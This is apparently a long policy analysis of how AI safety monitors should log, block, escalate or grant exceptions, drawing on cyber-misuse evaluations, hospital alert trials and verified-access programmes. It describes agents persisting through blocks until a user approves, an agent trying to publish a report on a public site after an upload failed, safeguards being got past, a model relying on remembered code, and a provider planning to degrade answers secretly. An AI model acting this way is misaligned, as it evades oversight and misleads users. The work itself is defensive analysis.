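| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 | about 0.15 |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so this is the right comparison for r, which is measured against what a misuser could have done without the block. With s at 0.6, a block would avert 64% of the harm if r is 0.60 and all of it if r is 0. The last two rows are probably more relevant to a thief, who gains little from an attack that stalls halfway. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once, and a patient attacker can run a model more than ten times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so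 both kinds of model would probably fail more often against a real one.

The zero in the last row was soon out of date. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April had shown one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had observed, did so in 56. That gives an r of about 0.9 against Mythos Preview. Against the models that the institutes tested in July, which succeeded on about half the flaws, r would be about 0.25 if the two sets of tests were comparable. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open-weight ones are dangerous, so an independent repeat of the test would help.

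An independent evaluation of GLM-5.3 found less. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests of finding flaws in open-source code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. GLM-5.3 might therefore do worse on software it has never seen. But Irregular has found that closed models also use remembered code, so the ratio between GLM-5.3 and closed models might not change much.

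These results suggest that blocking a particular kind of attack becomes less useful over time. If an open-weight model catches up on that attack after six months, r rises toward 1 and the share averted in the earlier example falls from 70% toward 40%. That 40% remains because 40% of the blocked misusers never manage to move. David Sacks's argument that American models needn't refuse what Chinese models will do addresses r but leaves out s.

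### Defenders who lose more than attackers

After the Hugging Face attack, some security experts argued that blocks hurt defenders more than attackers. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers can use other capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage", according to CNA. He expects this disadvantage to grow as open-weight models improve.

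The formula for misusers shows when he would be right. Blocked users lose, on average, 1 − s × r of the help the model would have given them, whether they are attacking or defending. Suppose 60% of attackers can move to an open-weight model (s = 0.6) but only 30% of defenders can (s = 0.3), because the others lack the hardware or need their employer's permission. With r at 0.5, attackers lose 70% of the help they wanted and defenders lose 85%. With r at 1, attackers lose 40% and defenders lose 70%. The difference doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points when the open-weight model catches up, as Olejnik predicts.

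The difference comes from the two values of s, so it disappears if defenders can switch models as easily as attackers. Hugging Face could, and following its advice to have a local model ready before an incident would raise s for other defenders. A small hospital with no AI specialists would find it harder to switch. The argument also applies more strongly to wrongful blocks than to blocking in general, because if a monitor could tell attackers from defenders, only attackers would lose the 40% to 70% in this example.

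One reply is that delaying attackers is worth something even if they eventually get an equally good model. UK AISI calls this delay a "preparation time", in which defenders who can use the best closed models fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month, 66% would be left after four months and 48% after seven, so a lag of four to seven months would remove about a third to a half of the targets.

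But this reply only works if defenders can use the best models during those months. If the monitor blocks defenders too, the delay is mostly wasted, because hardly anyone is using it to fix things. The reply is therefore a much weaker argument for blocking everyone who handles attack code than for blocking attackers. In CNA's article, the analyst Shrenik Kothari similarly recommends replacing uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation".

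Another reply is that many misusers won't bother to move. The studies of crime displacement partly support this, because on average less crime moved than was prevented. For AI models, there is little evidence beyond single cases, such as the malicious user Cisco Talos observed. Price won't keep many people from switching. UK AISI estimates that a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The value of s may be lower than 0.6 for a bored teenager and higher for a criminal group that employs programmers.

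Another reply is that open-weight models are weaker at the hardest attacks, as the Kimi K3 results show. This is the best-supported reply, because two government institutes measured it, but it also goes out of date the fastest. GLM-5.3 came out within weeks of the Kimi K3 assessment and, if Anthropic's figures are right, could already do some of what Kimi K3 couldn't.

### Relaxing safeguards when a rival has none

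If r and s are both close to 1, a developer's blocks prevent almost no harm and still hinder honest users. Some developers have therefore reserved the right to loosen their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without such safeguards. They do so in *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out the tests and protections a company will apply as its models become more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

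The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a section on *marginal risk*, the harm a developer adds to what would happen anyway. It allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements after confirming that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards because it would add little to the risk, and it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

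The main objection is that this invites a race in which each company cites the others as a reason to block less. Suppose two developers have equally good hosted models. While both block, misusers can only move to a weaker open-weight model, and each developer's blocks avert 70% of the harm. Then one developer stops blocking. Misusers blocked by the other can now move to an equally good model, so s rises to 0.9 and r to 1, and the remaining blocks avert only 10%. The second developer concludes that its blocks hardly matter and stops too. Neither has much reason to start again, because a developer that blocked alone would avert only 10%. Each developer is right about the effect of its own blocks, but their combined decisions lose the 70% reduction in harm they had when both blocked.

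OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival was meant to prevent this. If every developer followed the same condition, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards, because there would be no less careful rival to point to. The condition does much less when one developer has no such rule, because the others may then weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly more protective than that developer.

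The developer that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the condition is met, and it can choose which evidence to cite. In the summer of 2026, a company could have cited the Kimi K3 assessment to show that open-weight models couldn't complete the worst attacks, or Anthropic's GLM-5.3 tests to show that they nearly matched a leading closed model. An outside body such as UK AISI would be a better judge, because it wouldn't lose customers whichever way it decided.

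The case for relaxing safeguards is stronger when the rival's model is open-weight. A company that hosts its model can restore its safeguards later, so other developers have a reason to keep theirs in place until it does. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so waiting won't bring r back down. But the developer has reason to relax safeguards only for tasks that the open-weight model does well. If that model can hack only as well as last winter's models, its release doesn't justify unblocking the hacking abilities of this winter's models or loosening a biology classifier.

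## Choosing whether the monitor logs, flags, blocks or escalates

The software firm can let its monitor block some actions, log others and send a few to a person. Each choice affects how much harm gets through and how many engineers look for a way around the monitor. The best controlled evidence on the effect of a stronger response comes from two hospital trials published in 2010. In both, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested warnings about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and becomes more dangerous when taken with certain other medicines.

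### Two trials of warnings to prescribers

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to see either a passive alert or one that required a response when they ordered warfarin together with an NSAID, the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Prescribers gave up the order after 28% of the 560 passive alerts and 25% of the 464 that required a response. There was no sign that requiring a response made them more careful, though the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a modest benefit or a doubling of the odds of an inappropriate order.

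The other trial concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. It compared what Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls a "nearly hard stop" with the usual practice at two of its hospitals, a phone call from a pharmacist. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the prescriber saw a pop-up window saying that the order couldn't go through. The prescriber could then either state on the order that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or bypass the ordering system by phoning the pharmacist.

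In this trial of 1,981 clinicians, those facing the block gave the desired response to 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

If the blocked prescribers had responded like the control group, they would have given the desired response to about 26 alerts instead of 111. The block therefore changed about 85 decisions, or roughly 21 for every delayed treatment. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which a count of prescriptions doesn't measure.

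The trial's measure of success also misses some of what prescribers did. A "desired response" meant not reordering the drug within ten minutes, so it included doctors who reordered it after eleven minutes and doctors who wrongly gave up on a drug the patient needed. The ten-minute limit may also have been unfair to the control group, because a pharmacist who phoned after fifteen minutes could still have changed the prescription.

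Together, the trials suggest that a block can change behaviour where a demand for a response doesn't. However, they didn't compare the two directly, because they used different drug combinations and control groups. Even with the near-hard stop, prescribers reordered the drug within ten minutes of 43% of the alerts.

### Hard stops in other hospitals

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in the strict sense. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that only four studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which reminded staff to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, and neither was clearly better than the other. No study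 compared how often patients were harmed under each kind.

Three of the ten studies that asked about users' experience found that staff disliked the hard stops and worked around them. When one hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, they avoided the template, and the purpose went unrecorded as often as before. In another study, the researchers suspected users of entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. In a third, many doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment the fastest way they could, even when that left inaccurate or contradictory records. False entries can be worse than missing ones, because the next doctor may rely on them.

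Staff accepted hard stops more readily when designers had involved them, revised the alerts several times and responded quickly to complaints. According to one study, its alert was probably well accepted because it rarely appeared. The software firm could expect similar acceptance of a block that affects each engineer once a month, but not of one that stops its security testers fourteen times a day.

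A newer review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), covers prescribing alerts of all kinds. It found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing, including all four that used only passive alerts. None of the randomised trials tested passive alerts, so the review doesn't show that they work as well as interruptive ones. Non-randomised studies, which are weaker evidence, were also more likely to find a benefit (about 89%, compared with 62% of the 13 randomised trials).

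The review counts the near-hard stop as a success because it changed prescribing, although the trial ended early because of delayed treatment. Few studies looked at what happened to patients. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that studies of these systems usually report either benefits or harms, so the net effect is hard to estimate. A firm testing its monitor should record both, for example by counting the accidents that blocks prevent and the outages they prolong.

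### Falling back to a weaker model

AI developers have introduced responses that fall between a warning and a refusal, such as *fallback routing*, which passes a suspicious request to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that, at launch, requests that triggered Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier went to the older Opus 4.8 and users received a notice.

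Switching people to a less capable model gives them less reason to leave than refusing does, because they still get an answer. How much they lose depends on the task. When Anthropic examined the technique Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable 5's safeguards, it found that Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. An engineer who wanted only that kind of help would lose little by being switched, but an attacker could still get the same help.

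The earlier formula for misuse can include a fallback model. In the plain-refusal example, 60% of blocked misusers moved to an open-weight model and did half the harm there, so 30% of the harm remained. Suppose the provider instead falls back to a model that lets misusers do 30% of the original harm. The 60% who can move still do so, and the other 40% use the fallback model, so 42% of the harm remains. If the fallback model is as useful to misusers as the open-weight one, nobody gains by leaving, but 50% of the harm remains. The provider accepts the extra harm in order to keep honest users and see what misusers ask next.

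Fallback doesn't always prevent an interruption. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that customers who connect their own software to the model must configure the fallback to a weaker model themselves, or a flagged request is refused. They also get a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded. A firm that expects its overnight agents to carry on with the weaker model should test both cases.

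Fallback can also spoil work that depends on knowing which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

### Handing control to the user after repeated blocks

Claude Code hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user never has to deal with a mistaken block if the agent finds a safe alternative, so they have less reason to switch the monitor off.

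When an agent's action fails or is blocked, the alternative it tries can be dangerous. Anthropic describes an internal session in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier stopped it, and the user decided what to do next. A monitor that tells an agent to try another action therefore has to check that action as strictly as the original.

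The limit of three also means that an agent can turn a block into a request for approval by persisting, and a user who wants the work finished is a weak last check. Suppose an agent pursues a harmful goal with three different commands, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. In the other 57% of cases, the user decides. If users approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, the harm would happen about 92% of the time overall. This is close to a worst case, because agents usually look for something safer after a block, a classifier that blocks one command will probably recognise a variation of it, and a user who rarely sees prompts may read them more carefully.

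Some users would reach the limit of twenty blocks much sooner than others. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent makes about 5,000 harmless calls before twenty are wrongly blocked. The firm's security testers, who have 15% of their calls blocked, would reach twenty after about 133 calls. Their 200-call sessions would nearly always revert to manual approval, and manual approval drives people to skip permission checks.

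### Agents that ask or suggest an alternative

The monitored agent can also respond to a risk before any monitor does. It can ask for missing information, request confirmation or propose another way to reach the goal. Proposing another way gives the user the least reason to switch to a different system, because the work continues.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models do this. The researchers stopped 157 recorded agent tasks at a risky decision and had 20 models continue from there. They also changed one detail at a time. For example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the program running on it changes from video-editing software to an intensive-care monitor.

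When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the most capable closed models rarely refused and acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was no safe way, they most often proposed an alternative but still acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases, compared with 58% to 83% for general-purpose open-weight models. The scenarios were built around a risk and other models judged the results, so these rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents in ordinary work. They do show that an agent's own caution isn't reliable enough to replace a monitor where the harm would be severe.

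In the study, 52% of the responses that had been safe became unsafe when the researchers removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect. This suggests that when people turn a monitor off, agents don't become careful enough to make up for the missing check.

### Comparing the cost of each response

A firm can compare these responses by estimating what each costs per suspicious action. As before, logging costs p × C_h on average and blocking costs (1 − p) × C_b, where p is the probability of harm, C_h its cost and C_b the cost of a wrongful block. If a person reviews the action, let C_r be the cost of their time and the delay, and e the share of harmful actions they mistakenly approve. Then:

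cost of asking a person = C_r + p × e × C_h

Suppose p is 2%, a wrongful block costs $50 and a review costs $10. The best response depends on whether the firm can undo the harm and who does the review:

| Response | Permanent harm ($10,000) | Harm a backup can undo ($100) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | $200 | $2 |
| Block | $49 | $49 |
| Ask a colleague who misses 10% | $30 | $10 |
| Ask a hurried user who misses 86% | $182 | $12 |

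When the harm is permanent, asking the colleague costs the least, and asking the hurried user saves little compared with letting everything through. The break-even point is a reviewer miss rate of about one harmful action in five. When a backup can undo the harm, logging costs the least, so the firm may gain more from better backups than from a better monitor.

The calculation also shows what counts as "low" precision. If the reviewer is the careful colleague and the harm is permanent, blocking is cheaper than asking when more than about 4% of suspicious actions are harmful. If the work is urgent and a wrongful block costs $500, that threshold rises to about 33%. These figures don't account for reviewers who refuse harmless work. Like the earlier threshold, they also leave out engineers who react to a block by turning the monitor off.

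Escalation also depends on having enough reviewers. The firm's monitor raises about 4,083 suspicions a month. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 340 hours, or two people's full-time work. If only one in twenty could lead to permanent harm, reviewing just those would take 17 hours.

A reviewer can also spare people from false alarms. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a trial in which notices about patients' existing prescriptions for certain blood thinners go first to a pharmacist, who decides whether to contact the prescriber. For new prescriptions, the alert includes a button for requesting a pharmacist's review. The software firm could copy both methods by sending uncertain cases to a security colleague first and giving engineers a button to request a review.

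### A decision table

The following table combines these costs with how easily people could do the blocked work elsewhere. It is a starting point based on the reasoning above, and nobody has tested it in practice.

| Possible harm | Block precision | Ease of substitution | Urgency | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor or quickly reversible | Any | Any | Any | Log |
| Serious but recoverable | Low | Easy | Any | Flag, with a warning the person can dismiss |
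| Serious and permanent | High | Hard | Low | Block |
| Serious and permanent | Low | Hard | Low | Escalate to someone with no stake in the deadline |
| Serious and permanent | Low | Easy | High | Escalate to someone on call, or fall back to a weaker model |
| Catastrophic | Any | Hard | Any | Block, with verified access for specialists |

Severity is the first consideration, because a mistake that someone can quickly undo rarely justifies stopping the work. A milder response also makes more sense when people can easily take blocked work to a tool that nobody monitors. That risk matters less if the firm can protect the data or system directly, for example with a rule on the database server that applies to every tool connecting to it.

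When a case falls between two rows and the harm is recoverable, the firm should start with the milder response and strengthen it if the log shows accidents. If the harm is permanent, the firm should start with the stronger response, because it can't learn by trial and error.

### Deleting production data

Suppose an agent wants to delete customer records from a live database. The harm would be serious, and permanent if there is no backup. Most of the monitor's detections are false positives, the work can usually wait, and an engineer can easily type the command by hand.

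The firm should first try to make the deletion reversible. If the server copies the data before deleting it and keeps the copy for thirty days, most deletions can move to the top row of the table, where the monitor only logs them. A colleague outside the project should approve any deletion that must be permanent, such as one required by privacy law. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems instead of relying on auto mode.

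The approval rule should be on the database server, so that an engineer can't avoid it by typing the command by hand. If nobody answers the approval request, the data should stay where it is, since the firm can still delete it tomorrow but may never recover it once it's deleted. During an outage caused by a full disk, the engineer could move the files to other storage without waiting for approval.

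### A question about a pathogen

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to make a virus spread more easily. Almost everyone who asks is a legitimate researcher or student, but misuse could cause catastrophic and permanent harm. If the chance of misuse were one in a million and the damage $1 billion, the expected harm would be $1,000 per request, far more than the $50 cost of a wrongful block.

Warnings and logs would do little here, because a malicious user can dismiss a warning and an investigator who reads the log next week may be too late. The provider should therefore block the request and route less dangerous biology questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Most research can wait a day for approval, except during an outbreak.

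A subject's potential for severe harm doesn't justify blocking everything related to it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after its launch triggered a downgrade. A school textbook answers that question, so blocking it prevents practically no harm and gives biologists a reason to try another model.

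### Analysing an attack log

Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026 had almost the opposite features. The commands in its log had already run, so explaining them to the victim could do little further damage. The work was urgent, and the team had an open-weight model available. Refusing the request therefore prevented little harm and moved the work to a model the providers could not monitor.

A monitor that judges what the model reads can easily make this mistake. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover files, search results and other material as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Anthropic has reason to check this material because a file can contain harmful instructions, but nearly every line of an attack log will look harmful.

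The provider could apply stricter rules to the model's answer than to the log. It could allow a timeline or a list of stolen credentials and flag the session for later review, but block a request to turn the log's exploit code into a working attack on another company. For users it hasn't verified, it could fall back to an older model, provided that model's safeguards don't refuse the log too. This wouldn't prevent all harm, because an attacker could use the same service to learn what traces he had left.

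### When principals disagree about the authority level

The parties that a monitor serves will often disagree about how much authority it should have. Before a release, a product manager at a software firm might want the monitor to warn instead of block, while the security team wants it to keep blocking. The firm's customers, whose data is at risk, may know nothing about the dispute.

Under one workable rule, any principal may strengthen the monitor's response, but only the principal responsible for the potential victims may weaken it. An engineer could loosen checks on their own test files, and the head of security could do the same for the firm's internal data. Neither could lower a provider's safeguards against biological weapons, because neither is responsible for the people who would be harmed. Claude Code partly follows this rule, since administrators can add hard denies that the classifier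 enforces regardless of what their staff write. Microsoft's Foundry departs from it by letting an agent's looser controls replace stricter ones on the model.

The rule won't settle every dispute, because a block can also cause harm. The ethics board in Strom's antibiotic trial first objected that the control group would go without a block that seemed certain to help. It allowed the trial on the condition that the researchers watch for harm and stop early if they found any, then ended it when the block itself caused harm. The board had no need to defend the software, and it had agreed on grounds for stopping before anyone knew the results.

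The software firm could do the same. Before it turns on blocking for incident response, it could agree that if wrongful blocks prolong two outages in one month, the monitor will only issue warnings until someone outside both teams has reviewed the blocking. It should also agree what would restore blocking, such as one deletion of live data that a block would have prevented.

People also need to know when a monitor has changed the result of their work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to quietly give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced AI models. It wrote that the change "will not be visible to the user". Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the statement "appalling". A day later, Anthropic announced that it would switch those users openly to Opus 4.8.

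Secretly degrading answers reduces the incentive to bypass the monitor, since people can't avoid a restriction they haven't noticed. But an honest researcher may publish results based on those answers, and anyone who learns of the practice has reason to distrust every other answer. Secret logging doesn't corrupt the user's work, so a provider has a better case for keeping an investigation into suspected misuse secret.

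The blocked person should at least learn that the monitor intervened, what category of problem it suspected and whom to ask. Anthropic's refusal message to software customers includes a category such as "cyber", which is enough to direct an honest user to the right team without revealing how close the request came to passing. When someone weakens the monitor, the other principals who rely on it should also know. A customer whose contract promises human approval for deletions should know before the firm replaces that approval with a warning.

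Three safeguards should stay in place whatever authority level the principals choose. The monitor should keep logging after it stops blocking, or nobody will be able to tell whether the milder setting caused more accidents. The people it blocks shouldn't be able to edit that log, or to change the monitor's settings on their own. Blocks on catastrophic harm should stay on during a dispute, since restoring them afterwards can't undo the damage.

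Even a fixed rule to keep logs can drive some work away. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private test prompts because of Anthropic's new data retention policy. A firm with similar concerns could keep the full text of requests briefly and the record of each decision for longer. It could still count blocks and changes to the settings, but it could no longer reread old requests to check whether the monitor had been right.

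## Granting exceptions without opening a permanent bypass

However carefully the software firm chooses what its monitor blocks, the monitor will stop some legitimate, urgent work. For example, an engineer may have to delete a corrupted table at three in the morning to restore a customer's service. If the firm offers no proper way to run that command, the engineer will probably switch the monitor off and may forget to switch it back on.

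An *exception* has five parts that a bypass lacks: a named person, a stated reason, a substitute safeguard, a time limit and a record. For the corrupted table, the firm could have the server copy the table first, then let that engineer run deletions on that server alone for two hours, with every command logged. Restarting the agent in an unchecked session would also let the engineer run the deletion, but it would let the agent run deletions too, on any server it can reach, until the session ends.

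### Bypass permits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have *safety instrumented systems*, which measure conditions such as pressure and shut the process down when those conditions become dangerous. Staff sometimes have to bypass part of a system, for example to test a sensor or start up the plant. In *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, Elliott quotes the rules for bypasses from IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems. He works for Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses, but the rules don't depend on its products.

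Under the standard, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. For instance, an operator might watch a second pressure gauge and be ready to shut the process down by hand. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. The plant must regularly review its instructions on these points. Key locks or passwords must protect the bypass switches from unauthorised use.

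The standard also suggests, but does not require, that plants enforce time limits on bypasses and restrict how many can be active at once. Limiting the number matters because two exceptions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, one engineer might be allowed to delete data because backups exist, while another is allowed to pause the backups.

Even a short bypass can add substantial risk if the safeguard is reliable. If an automatic shutdown fails in 1% of emergencies and the plant bypasses it for a fraction t of the year without a substitute, the share of emergencies without protection is 0.01 + 0.99t. That share doubles when t is about 1%, or less than four days a year. A monitor that misses 17% of harmful calls could be off for about 20% of calls before its overall miss rate doubled. Both figures assume that danger is no more likely during the bypass than at other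 times, which is optimistic for a plant that is starting up or an engineer repairing a live database.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' checklist *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) starts with whether staff can confirm why the device to be bypassed is there. It also covers who has the authority to increase the risk, and whether the plant has recorded the bypass as it would any other change to the process. The software firm could put the same questions to whoever grants an exception. A manager who doesn't know why a rule blocks bulk deletions can't judge what safeguard should replace it during a two-hour exception.

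None of this helps if nobody ends the bypass, as the Deepwater Horizon's reported five-year bypass showed. Elliott recommends showing the active bypasses again at each change of shift, so the new operator knows what is off and why. On-call engineers could do the same when they hand over.

### Break-glass access to patient records

A permit takes time, which a hospital may not have. Many hospitals restrict which patients' records a doctor can open, so a doctor treating an unconscious patient may be locked out of the record if the system doesn't link the two. *Break-glass access*, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets the doctor open the record at once after giving a reason. The system logs the access, and the hospital checks afterwards whether it was justified.

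Logging emergency access deters snooping only if someone reads the log. Suppose staff use emergency access 2,000 times a month and a privacy officer has time to check 100 cases at random. An employee who looks up a neighbour once has a 95% chance of not being checked. The officer would do better to start with cases where the employee lives near the patient or recorded no treatment. If most of the 2,000 cases turn out to be night doctors covering other wards, the hospital should give those doctors ordinary access, which would leave far fewer emergency cases to check.

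Checking an exception after granting it makes sense when delay is more dangerous than misuse. This is the case when treating an unconscious patient, and probably when a company is reading the log of an attack on its own servers, but not when someone asks for help making a virus spread more easily.

### Verified access to AI models

AI providers offer security professionals a longer-lasting exception called *verified access*, which loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Providers check the person because the request alone often doesn't reveal their intent. A prompt about exploiting a bug could guide an attacker, but according to Begeek, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues that exploiting a bug can be an essential step in confirming that it is real and needs fixing.

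Verifying users can change whether a monitor should block the same request. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for a working exploit intends harm, and verification admits 80% of honest applicants and 5% of dishonest ones. Among those admitted, about one in 16,000 intends harm. At the earlier costs of $5 for a wrongful block and $10,000 for harm, the monitor should block when the chance of harmful intent exceeds about 0.05%. It should therefore block the request from an unverified user (0.1%) and allow it from a verified one (0.006%). If a harmful answer costs $1 million, it should block both, which is a reason to apply some blocks to everyone, including verified users.

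The two largest programmes are OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access, called Trusted Access for Cyber in July 2026, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both have since divided their users into tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised attack testing and advanced vulnerability research |
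| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins and writing exploits |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the Blue and Red access tiers in August. Blue removed the monitors around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both models on advanced requests, such as getting around a login. Sol completed 1.5% with the monitors on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the monitors made almost no difference because Sol itself refused nearly everything. But these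 requests go beyond the work Blue is meant for, so the test doesn't show how much Blue helps with intended uses such as analysing malware.

According to OpenAI, Blue access normally reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, which require Red access for that. Approved access has no effect until an administrator enables it, and in the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then turn on a switch that is off by default. The switch is sensible because an engineer who needs looser safeguards for one task doesn't have to use them all day.

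In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a single level of access that lifted blocks on work with a legitimate defensive use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but never on ransomware or mass data theft. In October, Anthropic created three tiers and merged the programme with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations its Mythos models, its strongest at hacking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what remains forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay the same for everyone in the programme.

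Anthropic and OpenAI both add substitute safeguards, as a process plant would. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must also run background checks. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make their accounts harder to steal. But neither company's programme description sets a fixed end date for approvals, so a member could keep access long after the work that justified it has ended.

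Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Anthropic tested its access tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated hacking operations. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

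That last result, 68%, is about the same as the 67.6% success rate that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. So the monitor didn't limit a Red Team user on these tasks, and an impostor who passed the checks would have had almost the model's full ability. The test doesn't measure how many impostors pass. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

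### Complaints about the programmes

Chris Thompson complains that the limits shift almost daily, even for approved users, and these shifts have more than one cause. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still block some permitted work. In an approval letter, Anthropic (2026) offers members a form to report suspected false positives and says its staff will review the specific block. OpenAI responded with the new model, since the older GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. But some of the inconsistency is deliberate. A team with Blue access that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol returns to the standard safeguards, even though its work and approval haven't changed.

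Other critics object to who makes the decisions. Begeek reports that Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, disapproves of large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable in security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to the best models has become a competitive advantage, so AI companies now influence which security firms succeed.

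In October, Anthropic published some of its reasons for turning organisations away. It considers an applicant's main business, whether it can verify the applicant, and whether someone could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they are also political judgments about whose security work deserves help. The US government takes part in reviews for the Specialized tier, which partly addresses Dowd's complaint that companies decide alone, but this may not reassure a power company in a country on bad terms with Washington. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still makes the decision, so an independent reviewer would better address Dowd's complaint.

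The rules are also harder on small and foreign defenders. Anthropic's Red Team tier excludes independent researchers. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation or similar proof of standing needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and recent evidence of its work. According to Begeek, Anthropic reopened Mythos 5 in July to vetted American organisations only.

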